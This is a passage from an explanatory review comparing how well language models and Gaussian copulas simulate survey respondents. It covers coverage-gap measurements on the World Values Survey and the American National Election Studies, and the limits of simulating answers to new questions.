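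The copula's lead over the best language model is too small to be meaningful. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up audit, put the difference between such a copula and the best language-model result at 0.01, with a range of −0.07 to 0.09. It also found that samples of 100 are too small for the score to separate the best models from real people. The ranking also depends on the score's weights. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave more weight to group differences and to the pathway through engagement, the best language model led the copula 0.80 to 0.70.

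Other tests showed a clearer difference between the two approaches. A simple classifier could tell almost every employee simulated by a language model from a real one, whichever model had produced the answers, but it could not do so for employees generated by the copula fitted to the full sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used simulated employees to derive formulas that predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then applied those formulas to real people. Formulas derived from real employees explained 28 per cent of the variance in performance. Those derived from employees simulated by language models did worse on average than predicting the same value for everybody, although four of the 37 models matched the human result.

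The two approaches used very different information, since the copula learned from 163 people's answers to the same 68 questions. But showing language models some real employees' answers as examples did not close the gap. Adding the 11 facts to the copula hardly changed its score, which again suggests that a profile contains little information.

The copula produces only one completed questionnaire per person. To simulate a second round ten days later, it would also need the correlations between people's answers in the two rounds, and estimating those requires a real panel.

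#### Are there real people with no simulated counterpart?

Correlations describe pairs of questions, but a person is a combination of answers to all of them. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole respondents. For each real person, they find the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions are closest. The respondent coverage gap is

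$$\frac{D_{95}(\text{real person}\to\text{nearest simulated person})}{D_{95}(\text{real person}\to\text{nearest other real person})}$$

where $D_{95}$ is the distance that 95 per cent of people do not exceed. A value of 1 means that the simulation comes as close to real people as another human sample would. Higher values mean that some people have no simulated counterpart who thinks much like them.

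Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies. They compared groups of 100 simulated people with groups of 100 real people who shared the same attributes.

| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
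| Language models, calibrated to real totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each question drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models as they are | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Without calibration, all six language models covered the real population less well than a program that drew each answer independently. With calibration, they covered it better than that program but no better than the copula. So even with the right totals for every question, the models' combinations of answers left some people out.

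Measuring in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one, reveals two different causes. Llama-3.3-70B's simulated people were unusually close to some real respondents but left others without a close match, so they crowded around common combinations of views. On the election study, GPT-5.4-nano and two small open models produced people unlike anyone in the sample. More variety would help with the crowding but could make the second problem worse.

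Simulating more people is an inefficient way to close the gap. When Kumagae and Kaneko generated 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had reached 1.00. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed the gap by at most 0.033. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt helped every model, but none did better than the copula. This fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that simulated answers vary along far fewer independent dimensions than people's do, so the models cannot reproduce many of the combinations of answers that real people give.

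The statistical programs had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same groups of people used for scoring. The measure also does not assess reliability. Independent draws score fairly well because they scatter widely, even though they are the purest case of Simulation B. Hidden traits should improve coverage because they create unusual combinations of views that last, but Kumagae and Kaneko did not test hidden traits, backstories or fine-tuning.

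#### Questions nobody has asked

A copula needs measured totals and correlations, so it cannot simulate answers to a new question. The main reason for using a language model is that it can generate answers to questions that have not been asked before.

Hidden traits keep only part of this ability. A new question has no published totals or party tables, so a researcher would have to skip calibration. Without it, the error on Qwen at 90 per cent of human reliability rose from 1.65 to 1.87, still below the 2.32 of the best alternative. On Gemma the error was 2.13, about the same as the rebuilt Anthology's. The response distribution would also be as inaccurate as the model's own estimate of public opinion, and the new subject would need a stated deviation before simulated party members could disagree about it in the right way.

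Even for new questions, language models may predict answers well because they capture what the wording means rather than because they imitate a person. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with programs that only measure how similar questions are in meaning, and the language models did not always predict answers better. The test covered a specialized survey in English, and the programs used text models to measure similarity, so the comparison does not exclude language models entirely.

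The two approaches could also be combined. Bang and colleagues cite Ma and Powell (2025), who found that language models predict fairly well how strongly two attitudes correlate across a population. A researcher could use a model to estimate the totals and correlations for a new question, then generate the simulated people with a copula. The model would not have to play thousands of individuals, but every error in its estimates would carry over into the simulated population, and the researcher could detect those errors only by comparing the results with real people's answers.
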